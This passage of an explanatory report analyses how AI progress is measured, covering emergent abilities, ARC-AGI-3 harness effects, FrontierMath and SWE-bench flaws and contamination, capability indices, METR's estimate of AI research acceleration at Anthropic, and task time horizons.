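| 7 | 0.16% | 6.5 | 92% | 2.5 |

Progress per step is steady, since the error halves each year and the log-odds rise by 0.7 or 0.8. The share of whole tasks completed barely moves at first, then climbs by 20 points or more a year, then slows. If a single model delivered the second year's improvement, it would count as a jump under AI Impacts' definition, because the 7.2 points gained equal 14 years of progress at the previous year's rate of 0.5 points.

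Converting the whole-task score to log-odds doesn't recover the steady trend. The last column rises by 5.9 in the first year and by 0.7 in the final year, so progress appears to slow throughout. Log-odds straighten the curve only when an analyst applies them to the success rate on each step, and the analyst usually can't tell from a published score how many steps a task has.

Small tests make the flat part look even flatter. In year 1, a benchmark of 100 such tasks would have a 60% chance of recording no successes. Real systems also depart from the formula, because some notice and fix their mistakes while others do worse after an early one.

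### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones, and gives dozens of examples. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models' scores stayed close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, then rose sharply. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was the cause, but Google's PaLM later beat chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP without the major redesign they had suggested.

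Wei and colleagues anticipated the main objection to their examples, that a scoring rule with no partial credit can hide gradual improvement. They looked at six of the tasks and found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving while the scores stayed flat. But they considered this explanation incomplete, because scores also jumped on tests where the model only has to choose among a few options.

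Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo developed the objection into a theory in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Their mathematical model is essentially the multi-step calculation above, with tokens instead of steps, and they tested it in three ways.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When only completely correct answers earned credit, performance on answers of four or five digits rose sharply with model size. When the same answers were scored by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, small models that had seemed unable to do the arithmetic scored slightly above chance.

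Schaeffer and colleagues next examined the abilities that researchers had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. More than 92% of these appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the target text, and the other gives a point if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option. The second rule can produce a jump even on questions that don't require a long answer. On a question with two options, for example, raising the probability of the right one from 48% to 52% changes the mark from 0 to 1. When they rescored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, which is based on the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the truth, the jumps disappeared.

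Finally, they produced jumps on a task where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly.

Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that every jump is an illusion. They also concede that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences.

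### When only a complete solution is useful

The main reply is that a customer who needs finished 50-step tasks has no use for one with 49 correct steps. Between years 1 and 4 in the table, the number of usable results per hundred attempts rises from about 0.5 to 53. This increase is real even though the error per step falls smoothly. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the dispute is partly about what a score means for mastery of the task, not only about the mathematical form of the metric. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability that jumps on a pass-or-fail metric and rises smoothly on a finer one should still count as emergent.

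Much of the disagreement comes from confusing sharpness with unpredictability. The rise in completed tasks is sharp, but anyone who measured the error per step could have forecast it years ahead. A government worried about an attack that requires 50 correct steps can use the error per step as early warning of a rise in the completion rate, which is the measure of harm.

*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) found that scores across 19 models stayed near zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, then rose suddenly. A regression fitted to the weaker models predicted the stronger models' accuracy on every intermediate step and failed only on the last step. On one set of questions, the last step was a simple division, which is normally easy for models, so the paper suggests that errors had built up over the earlier steps.

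Other recent work finds abrupt changes that the scoring rule can't fully explain. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that learned to add numbers but started training from different random weights. The models' results fall into separate clusters instead of spreading around an average, even when the score is a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. The thresholds in pretraining loss that Du and colleagues found also remained under continuous scoring.

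These results don't establish how often frontier models gain abilities abruptly, because the clustering result comes from a narrow arithmetic task and the simultaneous breaks come from small models. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of such gains as contested. A jump in a percentage score is therefore weak evidence of a jump in the underlying ability until someone checks a finer measure.

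### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that come with no instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which designed it, describes the scoring in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). For each level a system completes, the basic formula is

level score = (human actions / system's actions)²

A system that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25% on the level, and one that takes three times as many scores 11%. The Foundation stops a run at five times the human number of actions. Later levels also carry more weight. In a game with five levels, a system that finished only the first, using three times as many actions as the human baseline, would score 0.7%. The formula therefore compresses early progress even more than a plain count of solved levels would.

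When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can remember. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

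OpenAI had complained about these differences two months earlier. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. Changing both settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra confirm that the harness greatly affects scores.

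*OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (The Next Web) notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the official test. That comparison changes both the model and the harness. The table separates the two changes and shows the gain from each on two scales.

| Change | Score before | Score after | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
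| Best model at launch to GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal software | 0.5% | 7.8% | 7.3 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, minimal software | 7.8% | 62.7% | 54.9 | 3.0 |
| Astra with Standard harness to Astra with Provider Adapter | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 | 6.4 |

Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is more than seven times as large as all the progress between launch and GPT-5.6 Sol when measured in percentage points, but the two are nearly equal in log-odds. Better models contributed more than better software to the total rise in percentage points (62 against 37), but less in log-odds (5.8 against 6.4).

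The log-odds figures need some caution because an ARC-AGI-3 score is an average of squared efficiencies, not a success rate. Its log-odds are therefore just a rescaling with no special meaning. Small differences in scores near 100% also change the log-odds a lot. The 99.9% run used Astra's "high" reasoning setting, while its "max" setting scored 98.6% with the same software. Using the 98.6% score would cut the last gain in log-odds from 6.4 to 3.7.

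The effect of the harness also varies with the model's settings. The Provider Adapter raised Astra's score by over 80 points at low reasoning effort, from 17.5% to 98.0%, but by only about 36 points at maximum effort. With the Provider Adapter, all six effort settings scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. Extra reasoning may have made little difference once the model could remember its earlier thoughts, but by then the games were also too easy to reveal a difference.

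The Standard results are the better series for a chart of takeoff because the software stays similarly minimal throughout, but they probably understate what people could already do with the models. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% without a harness built by Nvidia and cleared every level with it. Results from a harness built around particular games are weaker evidence of general ability. The ARC Prize Foundation describes one that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0.0% on another.

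It is also unclear where human level falls on this scale. The Foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two out of ten testers finished each one. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The scoring formula gives no extra credit beyond a 15% advantage, so a later model that needed only a quarter as many actions as the human baseline would score about the same.

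Once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to solve games well before they could do so efficiently. Efficiency is measured by the number of actions, which is a fairly fine-grained measure, so this result is some evidence of a real threshold within each game. ARC Prize doesn't consider Astra's result proof of human-level general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

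### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems, some of which would take a specialist several days. A model gets one point for a correct final answer and nothing otherwise. The best score was about 5% at the launch in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra (97.6% before rounding), which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems.

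The problems changed between those dates. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the corrected version released that June, for which Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch AI's announcements, says the corrections raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar.

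The corrections affected 19 of the 50 problems and left 31 unchanged. Even if every faulty problem had been impossible to get right, a model that missed at most one of the other 31 would have scored about 60% on the original set, still a very large improvement from 5%. The corrections therefore account for at most about 38 points of the 93-point rise, and probably fewer, because some of the faulty problems may have been solvable.

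The testing conditions changed as well. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens in November 2025 because they were increasingly running out. Epoch AI reran a selection of recent, high-performing models with the larger budget, but the starting score of about 5% predates the change, so the budget may account for part of the rise. Technical problems also affected some results. xAI's Grok 4 scored 2% in July 2025, but connection failures affected eight of its 48 attempts, and Epoch AI generally had to mark those as wrong.

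Scores are noisy because there are so few problems, each worth over two points. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems (13%) in each of two runs, though not the same six, and solved eight (17%) at least once. Noise of this size matters little when measuring a rise of more than 90 points, but it can easily change which of two rival models is ahead.

OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to 28 of the 48 original private problems and their solutions, so its models may have trained on them. Access alone can't explain Astra's 97.6%, however, because Epoch AI kept the other 20 problems to itself. Astra missed only one problem overall, so it missed at most one of those that remained in the corrected set.

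### How the top of a scale hides progress

SWE-bench Verified shows what can go wrong as scores approach the maximum. It contains 500 programming problems from public software projects, and a model's code has to pass tests that the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark had caused the slowdown.

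OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 problems that its model o3 often failed. The engineers judged 59.4% of the problems seriously flawed. In one case, the hidden tests called a function by a name that wasn't in the problem description, so correct code that used any other name would fail.

That percentage corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve them honestly, the real maximum would be about 83.6%. Measured against 100%, the share of problems left to solve fell from 25.1% to 19.1% in those six months, a reduction of about a quarter. Measured against 83.6%, it fell from 8.7% to 2.7%, a reduction of more than two thirds. Lee similarly explains that MMLU scores stop near 93% because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

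Training on test items, by contrast, raises scores without improving ability. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it drew on the software's release notes to work out an option that the problem description didn't specify. OpenAI then probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and all three could reproduce parts of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the six-month rise. A score of 80.9% could therefore come from a very capable model marked down by faulty tests or from a weaker model that had memorized some of the solutions.

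Models can also gain an advantage by practising on similar problems, without seeing the test itself. The ARC Prize Foundation thinks this happened with the two earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks, possibly by accident. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to colours in its reasoning, even though its instructions didn't include the colour code.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended a harder test called SWE-bench Pro. The best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. If that estimate is right, only about 70% of the tasks were sound, so at least about ten points of the top score came from broken ones. Models could pass some broken tasks because the tests accepted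 incomplete fixes.

Retiring a benchmark also interrupts the historical record. The same model can score 80% on the old test and 23% on the new one, and neither score shows how much harder the new test is. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argues that benchmarks in general saturate so quickly that no single one can support a long-term trend. A chart that covers a whole takeoff therefore needs to put many tests on one scale.

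## Combined capability indices

A capability index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. The best-known public example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI maintains. Anthropic keeps an internal version called AECI. An index lets an analyst plot GPT-3.5 and the newest models on one chart, even though any test hard enough for the newest models would have been far too hard for GPT-3.5.

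### From test scores to one scale

The method borrows from item response theory, which exam boards use to compare candidates who sat different papers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the version behind the ECI. Every model has an ability C, and every benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness α. The expected score is a logistic function (an S-curve) of the difference between ability and difficulty:

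score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. As ability rises above that level, the score climbs towards 100%. It climbs faster when α is high, which happens when the benchmark's problems are about equally hard.

Nobody can observe C, D or α directly, so a program starts with a guess for each, predicts every score, and adjusts the guesses until the squared errors stop shrinking. The Rosetta Stone paper fits 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks this way. It drops any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because the method depends on models scored on several of the same benchmarks.

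The following made-up example shows why. Both tests have a steepness of 1, and the easy test has a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Score on easy test | Score on hard test | Implied ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | Not tested | 0 |
| Middle | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| New | Not tested | 73% | 5 |

The old and new models never took the same test, but we can compare them through the middle model, which took both tests. Its 88% on the easy test has log-odds of 2, so its ability is 2. Its 12% on the hard test has log-odds of −2, so that test's difficulty is 4. The new model's 73% on the hard test has log-odds of 1, so its ability is 5.

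Now suppose the hard test's steepness is 2. The same scores then imply a difficulty of 3 and an ability of 3.5 for the new model. The step from the old model to the middle one is still 2 units, but the step from the middle model to the new one shrinks from 3 units to 1.5, so progress slows down instead of speeding up. Determining which steepness is right requires at least two models of different ability that have taken both tests, and preferably many more.

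The fit also doesn't determine the units. Adding a constant to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving every steepness, so the scale needs two fixed values. The Rosetta Stone paper sets the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense quiz, to 0 and its steepness to 1, which puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the anchors that match the ECI, which are 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. If the first anchor is the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one Rosetta unit equals about 24 ECI points and GPT-4 scores about 125.

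Index scores, like Celsius temperatures, have no natural zero, so only gains can be compared. GPT-5's score is 66% higher than GPT-4's on one scale and 20% higher on the other, but these percentages are meaningless.

### What an index leaves out

An index largely solves saturation, because harder tests can continue to measure progress once models max out the old ones. On the Rosetta scale, the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or roughly 13 ECI points.

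The newest part of the line is the least certain. Few models score well on a new, very hard benchmark, so most results lie on the flat bottom of its S-curve. The Rosetta Stone paper suggests that it may overestimate the difficulty of such tests. The program estimates all values together, so later results can also shift the scores of older models.

Faulty questions and lucky guesses distort the fit unless the analyst corrects for them. For one of its indices, Epoch AI first rescales each score so that pure guessing counts as 0% and the best achievable score counts as 100%. On a test where guessing earns 25% and faulty questions cap the score at 93%, a raw score of 59% becomes 50% because it is halfway between the two.

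A single number also hides differences in which tasks a model is good at. Claude models do better than their index predicts on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tend to show the reverse. The Rosetta Stone paper cites an analysis that found a second dimension in the same data, nicknamed "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Two models with equal index scores could therefore pose quite different risks in areas such as hacking.

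The mix of benchmarks determines what the index measures. In the Rosetta Stone version, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding any information. Benchmark designers also favour tasks that a computer can grade, so mathematics and programming count for a lot, while managing a long project or negotiating with people barely counts. The scale also has no reference point for human performance, and entering people's scores as if each person were a model would give a range whose width depended on which benchmarks were included.

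### Tests for acceleration

An index lets researchers check whether progress has sped up across many tests at once. The Rosetta Stone paper fits two straight lines to the frontier and estimates from the data that they meet in April 2024. Growth was 0.35 units a year before that date and 0.69 after it, a ratio of 1.95.

That ratio fell just short of 2, the paper's threshold for declaring an acceleration. In the paper's tests on artificial data, when the pace of progress doubled, the method usually detected the change within two or three months, given moderate noise. But when progress never sped up, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. A break found by this method is therefore a reason to look further, but isn't convincing evidence by itself.

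In April 2026, Epoch AI ran a harder test on four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks. It compared eight kinds of curve on each metric, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. A curve flexible enough to fit past data closely does well on this test only if it also predicts later data.

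Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit used two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The label "reasoning model" is loose, because developers began using more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer around the same time.

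Of the four metrics, only WeirdML V2 was fitted best by a single straight line. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting developers have not been training for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break in the trend would be hard to detect. Epoch AI warns that the other three metrics focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easy, and that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

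It matters a great deal for takeoff whether reasoning models changed the pace of progress once or started a continuing acceleration. Two straight lines imply a single change, after which the pace stays constant. But on each metric, several curves that keep bending upwards predicted nearly as well, so these data can't settle the question.

### METR inside Anthropic

Seven months later, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, reported a more recent acceleration. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

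The newsletter thezvi quotes METR's list of what METR could see, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. In return, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* says the redactions covered estimates of how much training had sped up, how much progress came from compute, data and algorithms, forecasts for future models and the analysis of several bottlenecks.

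Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

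Several figures for the acceleration are in circulation, and they measure different things.

| Estimate | What it compares |
|---|---|
| 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Growth of Anthropic's AECI scores since October 2025 against growth before |
| 1.7 times | The same kind of comparison in Anthropic's document on its Haiku 5.5 model, without the newest internal models |
| 1.4 times | METR's result when it includes models from all developers |
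| 1.1 to 2.9 times | METR's results across different analysis choices |
| About 2 times (perhaps 1.3 or 3) | METR's overall judgement of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks |

The 95% interval excludes a constant rate, but it depends on one way of analysing the data. Other choices lower the estimate to 1.1, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence that outsiders can't see, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team.

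METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this substantially uncertain. If 80% refers to the extra growth, then AI accounts for 0.72 of the additional 0.9, and Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without it. METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and makes few fully autonomous contributions. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, staff put their own productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI. METR treats those answers as very weak evidence, and one person's speed-up on their own tasks may not speed up the company as much.

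According to the report, the estimate could be too high because AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It could also be too low, because some growth rates rose again recently and because AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces these reasons in German.

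Small differences around a factor of two matter because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for accelerated research. In August, Anthropic publicly described its speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The uncertainty in any of these estimates is far larger than the difference between 1.97 and 2.

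### Why the public frontier looks steadier

The best score on Epoch AI's public index has risen by a fairly steady 14 to 16 points a year since late 2024. thezvi accepts METR's conclusion but concedes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Anthropic's Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged rate of improvement.

Part of the difference comes from unreleased models. The Indian Express says three of them finished training between July and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku document because it includes new internal models. On that comparison, these models add only about 0.2, so most of the acceleration on Anthropic's index was present without them.

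Charts that mix released and unreleased models also need consistent dates. Suppose a developer gains 19 points between a model released in October 2025 and one that finishes training in October 2026, a rate of 19 points a year. If the second model is released three months later, the rate from release to release is only about 15 points a year.

A single company can also speed up by catching up with the frontier, even when the frontier itself isn't speeding up. The Rosetta Stone paper lists Claude Opus 4 at 2.26 and GPT-5 at 2.65, a gap of about nine ECI points, although GPT-5 was also a few months newer. Suppose the frontier gains 15 points every year, and a follower nine points behind has been gaining 12. If the follower draws level within a year, it gains 24 points in that year, double its previous rate, while the frontier still gains 15.

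METR's lower figure for all developers, 1.4, fits this explanation, but METR offers two others. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate. The other possibility is that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. In that case, the other companies' scores would be a poor guide to their models' real abilities, and the 1.4 would deserve less weight.

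The measured acceleration also depends on the baseline period. The Rosetta Stone paper's two growth rates convert to about 8 ECI points a year before April 2024 and 16 after it. Growth of 16 points in 2026 would be double the first rate but the same as the second. A baseline with one year from each period averages about 12 points a year, which would make the same growth look 1.3 times as fast. METR's overall judgement uses a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025, which mostly avoids the slow period for the frontier. But its benchmark comparison equates progress over the past year with progress over the two years from October 2023, and some of that time falls before April 2024.

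Future releases should help distinguish catching up from a lasting change of pace. If Anthropic was mostly catching up, its growth should fall back towards the usual rate once it leads. If Anthropic's research has doubled in speed and the company is at the frontier, the public index should start to rise faster as Anthropic releases its internal models.

### Could rising inputs explain it?

The Rosetta Stone paper finds that ability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, so compute that grows fivefold every year adds the same number of points to the index every year. Growth in compute speeds up the index only if compute grows by a larger factor each year than before. AI companies are spending far more on research than they used to, but for training compute, this explains faster progress less well than it seems to.

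The paper's estimates from three families of Llama models imply that a fivefold increase in training compute adds about 0.27 units on average. By a rough calculation, a developer that gains 0.55 units a year while increasing its training compute fivefold would have to increase it about 95-fold a year to reach 1.9 times that rate through compute alone. The highest and lowest of the three estimates give a range from about 60-fold to 300-fold. METR, which saw the actual figures, says it is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration.

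The objection is stronger for other inputs. Anthropic could have hired more researchers, bought more compute for experiments or collected better data, and Xataka mentions hiring as a possible cause. METR thought in advance that a large acceleration would be surprising, because research gets harder as it advances and some input would have had to grow a lot to offset that. Anthropic removed the evidence that would show how much each input contributed.

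AI is also hard to separate from other inputs when a company pays for AI agents to do research. An accountant would record the agents as higher spending, but METR could reasonably credit their results to AI. The distinction matters for takeoff because the research budget could stop growing. Extra staff would then stop adding to the acceleration, but agents could keep adding to it if each generation does better research for the same money.

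### What "1.9 times" assumes about index points

The 1.9 is a ratio of two gains, so the choice of anchors doesn't affect it. But it does depend on a point near the top of the scale representing as much progress as a point lower down.

Suppose a company's best score rises from 120 to 140 in two years and then to 159 in one. The score's growth has gone from 10 points a year to 19. On a rescaled index that counts each point above 140 as half a point, growth would go from 10 points a year to 9.5, and the acceleration would disappear.

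As with Elo ratings, the log-odds structure gives some reason to prefer the original version. Halving the points above 140 would worsen the fit on any test on which models on both sides of 140 get middling scores. But few tests cover such a wide range, and the spacing at the top depends mainly on how steep the newest tests are. If those tests were 1.5 times as steep as the program estimated, a gain of 19 points would shrink to about 13, and growth would have risen by less than a third.

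The Rosetta index tracks the logarithm of training compute and also correlates well with another outside measure, the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85), so equal steps on the index have corresponded roughly to equal multiples of task length. This is evidence for equal spacing only if equal multiples of task length count as equal progress. Someone who thinks going from one-hour to two-hour tasks is a much smaller advance than going from one-month to two-month tasks would say that progress was speeding up even while the index rose in a straight line.

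## The length of tasks AI can complete

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Hours of work are easier to picture than points on a capability index. METR introduced the metric in 2025, and its chart of time horizons has become one of the most widely cited pictures of AI progress.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

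Kwa, West and colleagues assembled 170 tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Most are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a skilled person from about one second to about 30 hours. Identifying which of four files is a shell script takes three seconds, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and getting a 30-fold speedup from a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

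METR timed professionals with about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. AI systems then attempt the same tasks several times each, and a program marks the results. For each system, METR fits the curve

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success and t is the task's length in minutes. The constant α is the system's log-odds on a one-minute task, and β is how far the log-odds fall each time the length doubles. At a 50% success rate the left side is zero, and at 80% it is ln 4, so

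50% horizon = 2^(α/β)

80% horizon = 2^((α − ln 4)/β)

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour problems also don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand workers could do them at the same time.

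Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly one fifth as long as 50% horizons. Ord's 2025 work on the half-lives of AI agents offers a simpler model, in which a system is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. Its chance of success is then

p = 2^(−t/H)

where H is the 50% horizon. Under this model the 80% horizon is 0.32 × H, so the gap is only about threefold. The table compares the two curves for a system with a 50% horizon of two hours.

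| Task length | Success with METR's curve (fivefold gap) | Success with equal risk every minute |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% | 92% |
| 1 hour | 64% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 36% | 25% |
| 16 hours | 14% | 0.4% |

METR's curve slopes gently, so the system fails more often on short tasks and succeeds more often on long ones than it would with a steeper curve. One likely reason is that tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, and averaging easy tasks with nearly impossible ones flattens the curve. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

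The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar. His *Misplaced panic over AI progress* argues that unreliability is the main problem with generative AI, and that a graph of 50% success doesn't address it. METR's reply to such objections is that 50% and 80% horizons show very similar trends, and that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short. If METR's curve held at 99%, a system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of about five minutes.

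Which success rate matters depends on the consequences of failure. An employer who can't easily check the work needs a high rate. A hacker who can keep trying may need only one success. If attempts were independent, six at a 50% success rate would give a 98% chance of at least one success. But GPT-5's results suggest that attempts are far from independent, so retrying would probably help little with the one-third of tasks it always failed.

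### From four minutes to sixteen hours

METR replaced its original tasks with a larger set, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. In March it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered recent values by up to 20%. The table gives METR's values, including rounded ones that Lee reported in April.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Before or after the March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|
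| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | Before |
| o1 | December 2024 | About 40 minutes | After |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | Before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes; about 3 hours | Before; after |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | After |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours | After |

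GPT-5's horizon on the original tasks was two hours and 17 minutes, so changing the tasks alone raised it by more than half.

The doubling time depends heavily on the period measured. The last column of the next table shows how long it would take, at each rate, to go from a 12-hour horizon to 167 hours, which Kwa and colleagues treat as a month of work.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | From 12 hours to a work month |
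|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original tasks | About 7 months | 3.3-fold | 27 months |
| Since 2019, January 2026 data | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 24 months |
| Since 2023, January 2026 data | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 16 months |
| Since 2024, January 2026 data | 89 days | 17-fold | 11 months |
| Later readings in 2026 | About 4 months | 8-fold | 15 months |

*METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January data, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year. It forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers use a sizable share of their compute for reinforcement learning and can no longer raise that share so quickly.

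### Where the test runs out

METR can estimate a system's horizon precisely only if the system fails enough of the long tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, and the 95% interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) adds that there are few tasks of the longest lengths, and that their human completion times are more often guesses. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and she then considered her forecast much too conservative.

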